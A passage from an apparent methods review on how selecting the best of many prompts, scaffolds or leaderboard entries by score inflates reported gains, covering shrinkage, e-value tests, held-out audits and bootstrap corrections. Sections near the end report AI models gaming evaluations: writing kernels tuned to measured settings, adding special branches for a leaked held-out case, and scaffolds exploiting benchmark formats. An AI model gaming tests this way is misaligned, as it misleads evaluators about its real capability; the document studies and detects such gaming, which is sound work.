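These methods assume normal errors with known variances and correlations, which fits small pass-or-fail tests poorly. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared corrections in simulated experiments with two options and 20 to 100 observations in total. With pass-or-fail outcomes, hybrid intervals and intervals from a single split contained the true value less often than they should in the smaller samples. Intervals based on empirical likelihood, which does not assume normal errors, contained it close to 95% of the time.

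Cross-fitting was best at removing the bias when the options were nearly equal, while the uncorrected score was best when one option was clearly ahead. Berman and colleagues also warn that the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable for correcting a maximum near a tie. Variants such as the m-out-of-N bootstrap, which draws smaller samples, fix this in theory, but their results depend heavily on the sample size chosen.

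### Shrinkage estimated from the scores

Smith and Winkler's correction requires a prior, which the evaluator can estimate from the scores using empirical Bayes. The evaluator subtracts the error variance from the observed variance of the scores and attributes the rest to real differences.

For example, suppose 20 configurations have a mean score of 31% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the winner scored 46%. The observed variance is 64. If the scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, about 42 of that variance is error and 22 reflects real differences between configurations. The reliability ratio is 22/64, or 0.34, so the evaluator keeps 34% of the winner's 15-point lead and reports about 36%.

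Twenty scores give only a rough estimate of the variance. The estimate could easily have been 43 or 85 instead of 64, which would give ratios of 0.03 and 0.50. A winner 15 points above the average would then get a corrected score between 31% and 39%.

The calculation also changes when configurations share tasks, because a shared error moves all the scores together and adds nothing to their spread. Hu and Tang therefore subtract only the private part of the error. For each pair of configurations, they take the difference between the two results on each task and estimate the private part as half the variance of that difference across tasks. If the correlation is 0.5 in the example, the private error variance is 21, the ratio rises to 0.67, and the corrected score is 41%. The correction removes the selection effect but not the luck that all configurations shared, which has a standard deviation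 of 4.6 points.

Hu and Tang tested this on prompts that language models had rewritten. With 16 selection tasks, the winners' measured advantages were 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinkage reduced the average error to 0.6 points. Single runs still had large errors, and the estimated ratio had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21. The normal model also overestimated the ratio when a few candidates were extreme.

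When the configurations' true rates are skewed, the correction can be too large or too small. A normal prior pulls a single outstanding configuration down too far, as in the earlier example where a score of 60% became about 41%. Broken configurations make the correction too small. If 18 configurations have a true rate of 30% and two always fail, the two broken ones make the real differences look large, so the correction lowers a lucky winner from about 42% to only 37%.

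Such failures may be common in automated searches. Hu and Tang found that most rewrites after the first were harmful and a few were catastrophic. Removing configurations that crash or never produce a valid answer before estimating the variance would reduce this error.

Andrews and colleagues found the same weakness in their neighbourhood data, where the true effects did not follow a bell curve. In their simulations, between 1% and just over 80% of empirical-Bayes intervals contained the true value, depending on the region.

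### Tests that allow continual checking

A test based on an e-value stays valid however often the evaluator checks the results. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the claim under test is false. In that case, it behaves like a gambler's wealth in a game that is fair or favors the house. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the game lasts.

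To test whether a configuration's true success rate exceeds 40%, an evaluator can start with a wealth of 1 and multiply it by 1.375 after each success and by 0.75 after each failure. At a true rate of exactly 40%, the average multiplier is 1, so the wealth is not expected to grow. The evaluator can check the wealth after every task and declare the threshold crossed as soon as it reaches 20. This takes about 70 tasks on average if the true rate is 55%, and about 23 if it is 70%.

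ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, uses the same idea to decide whether an agent that rewrites its own prompt should keep a change. For each proposed configuration, PACE works as follows:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Run the new and the current configuration on the same task. If both succeed or both fail, ignore the task.
3. If only the new one succeeds, multiply the wealth by 1.5. If only the current one succeeds, multiply it by 0.5.
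4. Adopt the new configuration as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, reject it.

If the new configuration is no better, it wins at most half of the tasks where the two differ, so the wealth does not grow on average. The chance of wrongly adopting it is at most 5%. Eight wins in a row are enough to adopt it, and each loss cancels about 1.7 wins.

PACE always bets half its wealth, which makes it insensitive to modest improvements. The wealth tends to grow only if the new configuration wins more than 63% of the tasks on which its result differs from the old one's. Suppose an improvement raises the success rate from 30% to 40%, all tasks are equally hard, and the two configurations' results are independent. The new configuration then wins 61% of the tasks on which they differ, so PACE will usually reject it, however many tasks there are. If instead the new configuration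 solves 15% of tasks that the old one fails, and fails 5% that the old one solves, it wins 75% of the differing tasks, but adoption still takes about 115 tasks in total. With a smaller bet, PACE would detect small improvements but take longer to accept large ones.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models, using 40 problems, mostly in school arithmetic, to select changes and another 120 to check the decisions. In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction whose removal raised accuracy by 57 to 74 points. Keeping every change that raised the score led to about three changes per run, 30% to 42% of which brought no real gain. PACE made only the one useful change. With a milder instruction, whose removal was worth 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average.

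In the second experiment, the prompts contained no planted flaw and the models answered with some randomness. The simple rule made 13 to 21 changes per run, and the check found that 72% to 100% of them brought no gain. PACE made fewer than one change per run.

The results support testing before adoption, but give little reason to prefer PACE to other tests. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks found the planted improvement just as reliably. The planted gains were also far larger than most that a search would produce, and the count of false changes includes harmless ones that left accuracy the same. The comparison did show that a correction can be too strict, because a method that limited the false discovery rate over the whole run missed the planted improvement altogether when ZayxShawn set its error level to 1%.

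### When the 5% guarantee fails

PACE's 5% error limit applies to each proposed change separately, so a search that tests 100 useless changes would adopt up to five on average. To limit the error over a whole run of unknown length, the evaluator could allow 2.5% for the first change and 1.25% for the second, halving the allowance each time. The tenth change would need a wealth of 20,480, or 25 wins in a row. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an agent that accepts changes only within a fixed total error budget. Any such budget makes later improvements harder to accept.

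Hu and Tang point out that the guarantee fails if the search first picks the best of K candidates and then tests only that one on the same tasks. With four useless candidates, the chance that at least one passes is up to 19% if their results are independent, and with 20 it is up to 64%. Requiring a wealth of 20 × K restores the 5% limit for candidates fixed in advance. For 20 candidates the required wealth is 400, which doubles the number of tasks needed to about 135 in the example with a true rate of 55%. Alternatively, the evaluator can pick the best candidate on some tasks and test it on others.

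Reusing tasks from round to round also breaks the guarantee, and no higher threshold of this kind restores it. If the search wrote a candidate after seeing which tasks failed, that candidate may win more than half of the differing tasks without being any better on new ones, so the bet is no longer fair. The search may also reject a better candidate because the current configuration was lucky on these tasks. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the proof does not cover this reuse. The acceptance rules Hu and Tang tested did not reliably beat the simple rule over whole runs.

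### How many independent configurations a pool contains

A search through 100 similar prompts offers fewer chances for a high score by luck than one through 100 unrelated configurations. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measured this for two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, on three text-classification tasks. It recorded whether the models answered each item correctly with each of 105 to 111 prompts, then simulated searches over 1 to 100 prompts with 20 to 200 items. The inflation in the winning score grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of items. It reached 8.8 points with 100 prompts and 100 items when the task was to tell subjective from objective sentences.

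The preprint estimated the effective number of prompts in two ways. The spectral participation ratio starts from the table of correlations between prompts. The eigenvalues of that table, λ₁ to λ_K, show how the variation divides among independent patterns, and the effective number is

N_eff = (λ₁ + … + λ_K)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_K²)

One estimator equals K if the prompts are uncorrelated and equally variable, and 1 if they all rise and fall together. The other, moment matching, finds the number of independent prompts that would produce the observed selection gap. By both estimates, each pool behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent prompts.

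The participation ratio describes how concentrated the variation is, and putting it into the formula for independent configurations underestimates the inflation. If every pair of K prompts has a correlation r, the ratio is K/(1 + (K − 1)r²), or 3.9 for 100 prompts with a correlation of 0.5. Suppose these prompts are equally good, with 50% accuracy on 100 items, so that each score has a standard error of 5 points. The formula for shared tasks gives an inflation of 8.9 points, close to the largest value in the study. Four independent prompts would give only about 5 points, and it would take about 16 to reach 8.9.

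The preprint compared six ways of reporting the winner: the raw score, a simple split of the items, cross-fitting, a bootstrap correction, and two union-bound corrections, one using the full number of prompts and the other the effective number. No method had a lower mean squared error than the correction using the effective number. The one using the full number overcorrected so much that the raw score was better.

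Two offsetting errors may explain part of this success. The usual union-bound correction subtracts the standard error times √(2 ln N). In the example with 100 prompts, it subtracts 15.2 points if N is 100 and 8.2 points if N is 3.9. The 8.2 is close to the true 8.9 because the participation ratio is too low and √(2 ln N) is too high when N is small. These errors may not cancel in other pools, so evaluators who have the full table of results should resample it to measure the inflation directly.

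Prompts written by a language model varied least. Their effective number was 2% to 4% of their actual number, against 14% to 24% for handwritten prompts and for paraphrases. Group size probably explains some of this difference. An effective number cannot be less than one, so the lowest figure, 1.7%, must come from a group of at least 59 prompts, more than half the pool. With a constant correlation of 0.5, the ratio of effective to actual number falls from 31% for ten prompts to 4% for 100.

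The preprint also compares its simulated searches with a real one. EvoPromptGA, an optimizer that breeds new prompts from the best earlier ones, produced inflation within the predicted 90% range on all three tasks. In these cases, ordinary selection from a correlated pool was enough to explain the inflation, without additional fitting to the items. A search led by a model that reads the failed tasks could behave differently.

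### Domains, checkpoints and unlogged trials

Evaluators usually test more than one model or hazard. For example, testing 20 configurations in each of five hazard domains at four checkpoints (versions saved during training) makes 400 comparisons. With 50 tasks in each domain, the Bonferroni correction then raises the threshold from 59.4% to 65.4%, which requires passing 33 tasks. The chance of detecting a true score of 55% in a given comparison drops from 29% to 8%.

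Which comparisons to correct together depends on the decision they inform. If each of five domains has its own safeguards, the evaluator can allow a 5% chance of a false trigger in each. The chance of at least one false trigger is then up to 23% if the domains are independent. If any trigger would stop the whole release, the 5% limit should apply to all five domains together. Scores from checkpoints tested on the same tasks are probably highly correlated, so resampling the maximum would help more for checkpoints than for different scaffolds.

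Held-out tests reduce the number of comparisons from 400 to five. In each domain, the evaluator searches freely over all 80 combinations of configuration and checkpoint, then tests only the winner on 50 fresh tasks. The five tests share the 5% error level, so each is run at 1%, which requires the winner to solve at least 29 tasks. The chance of detecting a true success rate of 55% is then 39%, almost five times as high as with 400 comparisons. Without fresh tasks, the evaluator can report a corrected interval for each of the five winners. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) notes that dividing the error level by the number of winners makes such intervals valid together.

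Unlogged trials undermine every correction that depends on the number of configurations tried. Suppose an evaluator tried 200 configurations, each with a true success rate of 40%, but discarded 180 and logged only 20. If the evaluator uses the threshold of 30 solved tasks meant for 20 independent configurations, the chance of a false claim is 49% instead of 6.5%. Empirical Bayes also fails, because discarding poor results raises the average of the remaining scores and reduces their spread.

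When the log is incomplete, the evaluator can still calculate how many configurations the search could have tried before the result stopped being significant. Under the exact test, a score of 31 out of 50 supports the claim of exceeding 40% only if the search tried at most 36 configurations. A score of 34 supports it for up to about 860. These limits assume that the configurations were written without feedback from the same tasks.

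## Experiments on prompt and scaffold search

Automated searches generate new configurations in every round based on earlier scores on the same tasks. Hu and Tang ran several hundred such searches over instructions for language models and checked the results on 600 held-out items, which shows how much of each reported gain was real.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Each search started from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, a Qwen model received the current instruction and four mistakes made with it, then wrote four new versions. The search scored these on the same search set of 16, 64 or 256 items every round, and kept the best one if it beat the current version (the incumbent). Hu and Tang call this rule greedy acceptance. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types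 (Banking77), and school arithmetic (GSM8K).

In exploratory runs, the first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current best, depending on the model and task. With a search set of 16 items, the winner's true lead over the average candidate in its round was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead. Across nine settings and search sets of 8 to 256 items, the normal model's reliability ratio was within 6 percentage points, on average, of the observed ratio of true lead to measured lead.

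Hu and Tang then wrote down five hypotheses and ran a larger study to test them. It covered four combinations of model and task, with nine variants of the search and eight random seeds for each. This time, the four mistakes came from a separate pool, so the model that wrote the instructions never saw the search items and couldn't write hints for them. The table shows the results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points. The true gain is the improvement over the starting instruction on the 600 held-out items.

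| Model and task | Inflation with 16 / 64 / 256 items | True gain with 16 / 64 / 256 items |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256, so using 16 times as many items cut the inflation by a factor of 4 to 13. This reduction confirmed one hypothesis, although it narrowly missed statistical significance on Banking77. For a single choice among fixed candidates, the normal formula gives a factor of 4 if noise is much larger than the real differences between candidates, and 16 if it is much smaller. The factors from the searches fall within that range, even though the searches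 made 20 choices in a row.

The other hypotheses had less support. Larger search sets led to better instructions on TREC but not on GSM8K. Searches with 16 items lowered Banking77 accuracy in the exploratory runs but not in later runs. The last two hypotheses concerned stricter acceptance rules, and neither rule beat greedy acceptance.

Evaluators rarely start from a one-sentence instruction, so Hu and Tang's experiment that started the search from a well-developed one may be more relevant to them. It used the newer Qwen3.5-4B and eight seeds. With 16 items, the average reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while true accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, of which 4.6 and 2.0 were real. A good starting instruction leaves less to improve, so luck accounts for more of any reported gain.

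### Lock-in and stricter acceptance rules

When a search reuses its tasks, an incumbent with a lucky score is hard to replace, an effect Hu and Tang call lock-in. Suppose the incumbent in the running example has a true success rate of 30% but scored 42% on the 50 tasks. A new configuration with a true rate of 36% is better, but if its errors are independent of the incumbent's, it will score above 42% only about 15% of the time. If the incumbent had scored its true 30%, the new configuration would beat it about 77% of the time.

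The data are consistent with lock-in. In searches with 16 items, the incumbent's score was inflated by an average of 7.6 points more than the starting instruction's in the first three rounds and 13.6 points more in the last ten. When a change replaced an earlier winner, its measured gain was too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points given by the formula for fresh items. Lock-in predicts a smaller overstatement than the formula does, because a new candidate's luck inflates the measured gain only to the extent that it exceeds the incumbent's.

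Lock-in may do more good than harm when most new versions are worse. When Hu and Tang drew 64 new items in every round, in one exploratory setting with three seeds, the searches accepted 33 changes instead of 16, but their final true gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Lock-in may also have had few large improvements to block. In the last ten rounds of searches with 256 items, only 2.3% of new versions were truly better than the incumbent by more than 1.8 points, about the size of the measurement error.

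Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules on 16 items:

- A McNemar test, which accepts a new version only if it wins significantly more of the items on which the two versions differ, accepted three changes in 16 searches on TREC. Its true gains were 7.4 and 12.3 points lower than those of greedy acceptance for the two models.
- A Bayesian rule, with a prior from pilot runs, ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average. The 95% interval runs from 4.3 points worse to 0.1 points better.
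- A rule that picks the best version on half the items and confirms it on the other half ended 1.6 points below, a difference that chance could explain.

The Bayesian rule did help with single decisions on fresh items, where the average greedy decision lowered true accuracy by 0.47 points and the Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better. In whole searches, however, lock-in may already make greedy acceptance cautious after the first few rounds, so a stricter rule has fewer mistakes to prevent. A stricter rule also does the most harm at the start, when the large improvements arrive. On TREC, the first round produced 38% to 54% of the final gain for the Qwen2.5 models, and a test on 16 items often rejects even a large improvement. The Bayesian rule did worst on GSM8K, where its prior came from a single pilot run.

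The final scores were also unreliable under the stricter rules. With the Bayesian rule and 16 items, they were still 10.5 to 22.2 points too high.

### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also tested two published prompt optimizers. In GEPA, a language model rewrites the instruction based on failures on training examples. GEPA returns the version with the best score on a validation set that it reuses throughout the search. MIPROv2 writes a pool of instructions and then searches it by Bayesian optimization. For both optimizers, Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks and a larger Qwen model wrote the instructions. Hu and Tang averaged the results over five seeds and gave the GEPA runs a budget of 1,000 evaluations. The table compares the gain in validation score with the gain on the 600 held-out items, in percentage points.

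| Optimizer and task | Reported gain, 16 items | True gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

These figures show what happens when someone reports the score that the optimizer used for selection. They don't cast doubt on GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets.

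GEPA's true gains were about the same with 16 validation items as with 256, because a smaller set leaves more of the evaluation budget for trying new instructions. With 2,250 evaluations on TREC, GEPA collected 91 instructions using 16 items and only nine using 256, and its true gains were 18.5 and 19.0 points, respectively. A small search set can therefore be good enough, as long as the reported score comes from tasks outside it. MIPROv2 had the same pool of instructions with both set sizes, and on TREC the larger set doubled its true gain by helping it choose among them.

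At these larger budgets, GEPA with 16 items overstated its gains by 1.5 to 1.9 times the amount the normal formula predicts. Hu and Tang point out that GEPA also uses the validation set to decide which instructions enter its pool, while the formula accounts for only the final choice.

In other prompt searches, gains on unseen items ranged from almost none to substantial. In *SPLICE* (2026), one search improved the score by 5.9 points on the items used for selection and by 0.1 on test items. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 searches gained an average of 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 on test items. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used only 24 tasks to choose a prompt, yet it raised the average score from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 tasks about new topics. That gain was smaller than the validation gain but far larger than chance could explain.

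*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) shows why the size of a gain is a poor guide to whether it is real. Two searches each reported a gain of 6.0 points. In one, this was less than chance typically produces when picking the best of several equally good candidates, and only 0.4 points remained on the test set. In the other, the gain exceeded 95% of such chance gains, and most of it remained on the test set.

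### What 64 unused items can do

Hu and Tang's remedy is a small held-out "audit set". After the search, the evaluator scores only the starting and final instructions on it. With 64 audit items, this takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 in a search with 16 items.

In 151 searches with 16 items, the reported gains were 10.8 points too high on average, with a root-mean-square error of 15.5 points. The audit removed the bias and cut the error to 5.7 points. Shrinking the reported gains using information from the search's log removed most of the average bias but left an error of 10.7 points, partly because the candidates' scores share some of the same random error.

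The true gain in these searches averaged 6.2 points, so an error of 5.7 points is still large. An audit of this size can reveal a badly inflated result but cannot show whether a 3-point gain is real. Doubling the audit set to 128 items reduces the error only to 4.4 points, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

### Searching for better scaffolds

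Agent scaffolds, also called harnesses, give a search many more things to change than a single instruction does. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether automatic scaffold search achieves more than spending the same budget on extra attempts. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks. Each method had five attempts per task, and the results are averages of two runs.

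When the methods could not see the test results, the starting scaffold solved 68.2% of the tasks and the evolved one solved 67.4%. Making five attempts with the starting scaffold and letting the model pick one raised the figure to 72.3%. When the methods could see the test results, the evolved scaffold solved 69.7% of the tasks in a single attempt, compared with 67.6% for the starting one. Five attempts with the starting scaffold solved 82.0% of the tasks at least once, compared with 79.0% for five attempts with scaffold search. Much of the apparent improvement from a new scaffold can therefore come from retrying.

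Wang and colleagues also divided the tasks into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the winner and 34 for a final test. The starting and evolved scaffolds both averaged 63.2% on the 34 test tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that the search is prone to severe overfitting, but their data are too noisy to show this. The gain on the full benchmark had been only 2.1 points, and the starting scaffold's score with GPT-5.4 mini differed by 2.5 points between two of their comparisons, so the evolved scaffold may never have been much better than the starting one.

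*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) provides clearer evidence that scaffold searches overstate their gains. The gain on held-out tasks was smaller than the gain on the search tasks in 13 of 15 settings, and less than half as large in eight. Using separate validation tasks to pick the winner raised the held-out score in 10 of 16 settings and lowered it in six. In 14 of the 16, the held-out gain was still smaller than the gain originally reported from the search.

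Scaffold changes can also produce large real gains. Wang and colleagues let agents revise their tools, skills and memory while playing the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, in which players must work out unfamiliar rules. This raised the average score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 43.3 to 77.5 and that of GPT-5.6 Terra from 21.1 to 38.2, with the same budget of 2,000 actions. Each agent adapted to the same game it was scored on, so the results do not measure a fixed scaffold's success rate on new games. They are more relevant to an attacker who has one target and gets detailed feedback from it.

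How much of a gain carries over also depends on how much the new tasks differ from the search tasks. In a small test in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a scaffold search on three research tasks raised the average score by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on others of the same kind, but brought no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task. An evaluator who wants to measure inflation should therefore draw the held-out tasks from the same population as the search tasks. Otherwise, the drop in gain will also include the effect of the difference between tasks.

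### When the same search gives different results

A repeated search may return a better or worse configuration. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, studied this with web-browsing agents that write notes after each task and consult them on later tasks. They ran two of these note-writing methods three times each on three benchmarks, using GPT-5-mini.

On 180 tasks involving the software site GitLab, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points for the plain agent and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank, one of the note-taking methods. The spread between runs was larger with note-taking in 17 of 24 comparisons. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because three runs give a poor estimate of spread and both note-taking methods were compared with the same baseline runs. The notes could plausibly cause the larger spread. When one agent could not get a map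 site to respond, it estimated distances with a formula. This sometimes worked, so the agent wrote it down, and the earlier the note appeared in a run, the more often the agent used it later.

The order of the tasks mattered even more. In the default order of the WebArena benchmark, which runs roughly from easy to hard, ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 1.5 points, a gain that could be due to chance. In shuffled orders, it lowered the rate by 4.5 points. Ye and colleagues recovered 31% of this loss by giving the note-writing step more information about the tasks and the environment. The task order is therefore part of such an agent's configuration, and a single run is weak evidence of how well the procedure performs.

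### Gains that appear without any training

Self-training changes a model's weights rather than its scaffold, but an evaluator also needs to know how much improvement the test would show if nothing had changed. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Phantom Gains* by giving an untrained copy of the model the same tests. They trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers for three rounds, then sampled 128 answers to each of 60 AIME problems.

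One common measure of new ability is the share of problems a model never solved before training that it solves at least once afterwards. When Xu and colleagues tested the untrained model twice, it appeared to have learned 7 of 25 such problems, or 28%. Over 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, the rate averaged 17.6%. The self-trained models scored between 17% and 36%. This is the winner's curse in reverse, because choosing problems on which the model scored zero also selects for bad luck, so the model tends to do better on the next test.

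Xu and colleagues replaced this measure with a stricter one. They pooled 11 tests of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 answers per problem, and checked whether the trained model solved each problem significantly more often. When they held out one of the 11 tests and treated it as if it came from a trained model, they never found an improvement. Of the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, self-training improved between zero and two per run. Training on a stronger model's answers improved 8 to 11, so the stricter measure could still detect real progress. The study covers one model and a short training schedule, and does not show that self-training can never add new abilities.

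Researchers who evaluate scaffolds can run the same check by testing the default configuration several times and treating one of the repeats as a new configuration. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) reviewed studies of self-improving AI and found such a control in only 19% of them, while 60% evaluated their results independently of selection. These shares are rough, since two reviewers agreed only 67% of the time on whether a study's evaluation was independent.

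### Kernels that fit the test

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor, for 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography. Each search ran for 10 to 15 rounds and kept a new kernel if it scored better on a few input settings, such as particular array sizes. The final kernel then ran once on a held-out setting. Measurement noise explains very little of the result, because repeated timings of the same program usually varied by less than 1% on tasks limited by computing speed.

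In 53 searches, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the starting one on the measured settings. In 16 of these, or 30%, the improvement failed to carry over to the held-out setting. An audit of the code found several causes:

- Nine kernels were tuned to the measured settings and slow on others. One by Opus 4.7 ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the measured settings, but at 0.90 times its speed on the held-out one.
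- Two gave wrong answers on the held-out setting.
- Three used a general strategy that happened to suit the measured data.
- Two were sound, but the hardware was already at its limit on the held-out setting, which left no room for improvement.

The 30% figure also leaves out some failures, because a held-out test works only if its contents are neither disclosed nor predictable during the search. Three task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out setting, and in four searches the model wrote a special branch for that setting and passed. In repeat searches without the disclosure, all four branches disappeared, and one kernel's held-out speed fell from 2.31 times the original to 0.68 times.

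### Telling luck, overfitting and gaming apart

A winning configuration's score can be too high because the search selected it partly by luck, because it has adapted to particular tasks, or because it exploits some feature of the test. The table shows what would happen to the false part of a gain in three kinds of re-test.

| Source of the false gain | Same tasks, new runs | New tasks, same benchmark | Same ability, different test |
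|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky runs | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
| Tasks that happen to suit the winner | Remains | Disappears | Disappears |
| Overfitting to the search tasks | Remains | Disappears | Disappears |
| Gaming a feature of the whole benchmark | Remains | Remains | Disappears |

A held-out set removes the first three errors but cannot distinguish a lucky match with the tasks from overfitting. One way to distinguish them is to control what information the search can access. In Hu and Tang's main study, the model never saw the search items, so the 13 to 20 points of inflation came from repeated selection by score, not from hints written for those items.

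Another way to detect overfitting is to compare the drop in error with what luck alone would produce. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent tried to predict a model's score on a full benchmark from 32 of its 107 tasks. Over 34 versions of its method, the error for the six models it could check fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error for a seventh, which it could not check, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. Picking the best of 34 unrelated methods would be very unlikely to bring the error so close to zero by luck, so the agent had almost certainly fitted its method to the six models.

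Gaming is the hardest to detect because a shortcut may work on every task in a benchmark. *Bad Genius* (2026) points out that tasks from one benchmark share file names, folder layouts and feedback formats. A scaffold that exploits these will improve on both the search tasks and the held-out tasks. An evaluator has to change the test's format or read the transcripts to find such shortcuts.

### From small models to dangerous capabilities

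Most of these experiments used small models, short tasks and automatic grading. Hu and Tang's largest model had 27 billion parameters, and they did not test agents or programming. Long agent tasks have more run noise, which would increase the inflation. But scaffolds for a strong model can differ more in their true success rates, which would make more of the winner's lead real, so it is unclear whether 13 to 20 points is too high or too low for a frontier model on a suite with 16 tasks. Experts who search by hand may also behave differently from these search programs, since they try fewer configurations but learn more from each failure.

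None of the experiments measured how often a search wrongly reports that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and few concern dangerous capabilities. One exception is *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), which studied ways to improve a hacking agent built on the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder. It split 90 tasks from a high-school hacking competition into 54 for development and 36 for testing, matched by difficulty. But a 30% success rate on 36 tasks would have a 95% interval of about ±15 points, so the test set is too small to detect most of the inflation that Hu and Tang found.

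## Re-analyses of public leaderboards

A public leaderboard involves the same kind of selection as an elicitation search, since many entries run on one set of tasks and readers look mainly at the top score. Each developer decides what to submit, so researchers can't control what is compared as they can in experiments on prompt and scaffold search. But some leaderboards publish every entry's result on every task, which lets researchers estimate afterwards how much of the top score was due to luck. Some also compare different scaffolds for the same model, much as an elicitation search does. In February 2026, three of the top seven entries on SWE-bench Verified ran Claude Opus 4.5 in different scaffolds.

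### The m-out-of-N bootstrap

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu and colleagues developed a correction for whole leaderboards called RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report). It uses the m-out-of-N bootstrap, which redraws fewer tasks (m) than the benchmark contains (N):

1. Draw m tasks at random, with replacement, and keep all entries' results on each task together. By default, m is N to the power of 0.9, which gives 268 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.
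2. Score and rank all the entries again on the drawn tasks.
3. For each rank, take the entry that now holds it, and subtract its score on all N tasks from its score on the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and average the differences for each rank.
5. Multiply each average by √(m/N), because scores on fewer tasks are noisier, and subtract the result from the published score at that rank.

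The ordinary bootstrap redraws all N tasks. It fails when entries are tied, because it treats chance gaps between their scores as real. Suppose one of two equally good entries is 2 points ahead by luck. It keeps that 2-point lead on average across the redrawn samples, so the entries look less evenly matched than they are and the estimated inflation is too small. Drawing fewer tasks increases the noise while the average lead stays at 2 points, which brings the comparison closer to a true tie.

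The size of this error can be calculated if all entries are equally good and the errors are normally distributed. On average, the bootstrap then removes a fraction 1/√(1 + m/N) of the inflation, which is 71% for the ordinary version and 81% when it resamples 268 of 500 tasks. Xu and colleagues found a similar reduction in simulations of two nearly equal entries on 500 tasks, where the correction cut the inflation in the winner's score from about 1.2 points to 0.2.

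Xu and colleagues proved that the remaining bias becomes negligible relative to the original bias as the benchmark grows, provided that m/N shrinks towards zero. With the default setting, m/N shrinks so slowly that it would fall to 0.1 only for a benchmark of 10 billion tasks. In the running example, with 20 equal configurations and 50 tasks, m is 33, and the correction would remove about 9.4 of the 12.1 points of inflation, leaving 2.7.

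A smaller m handles ties better but can hide real differences. When one of two entries was truly 10 points better, the winner's score had almost no inflation, yet the default correction lowered it by 0.2 points and a correction with 41 tasks lowered it by 0.8. In simulations with 2 to 100 entries, the default's error was within 8% of the most accurate setting's unless all the entries were tied. With 100 tied entries, it was about 50% larger. Berman and colleagues found that a very small m can overcorrect badly. Their smallest setting, N to the power of 0.45, would draw only five tasks from a suite of 50.

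### SWE-bench Verified and 13 other benchmarks

The SWE-bench Verified snapshot has 173 entries and 500 tasks. Two entries tied for first at 79.2%, and RULER lowers both scores by 0.9 points to 78.3%. If all entries were equally capable and their errors were independent, selection would inflate the top score by about 4.9 points. Real differences between entries and their shared tasks therefore seem to remove most of the potential winner's curse.

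The order at the top is much less certain than it looks from the scores. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the redrawn samples, and the third entry in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues group entries into tiers if their plausible ranges of ranks overlap. The top tier has 13 entries when the ranges cover 80% of the redrawn samples, and 24 when they cover 95%.

The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that a new record should beat the old one by more than the inflation. This is a useful warning but only a rough test, because the old record was also inflated and some of the inflation cancels in the difference between the scores. Comparing the two entries task by task would test more directly whether the new one is better.

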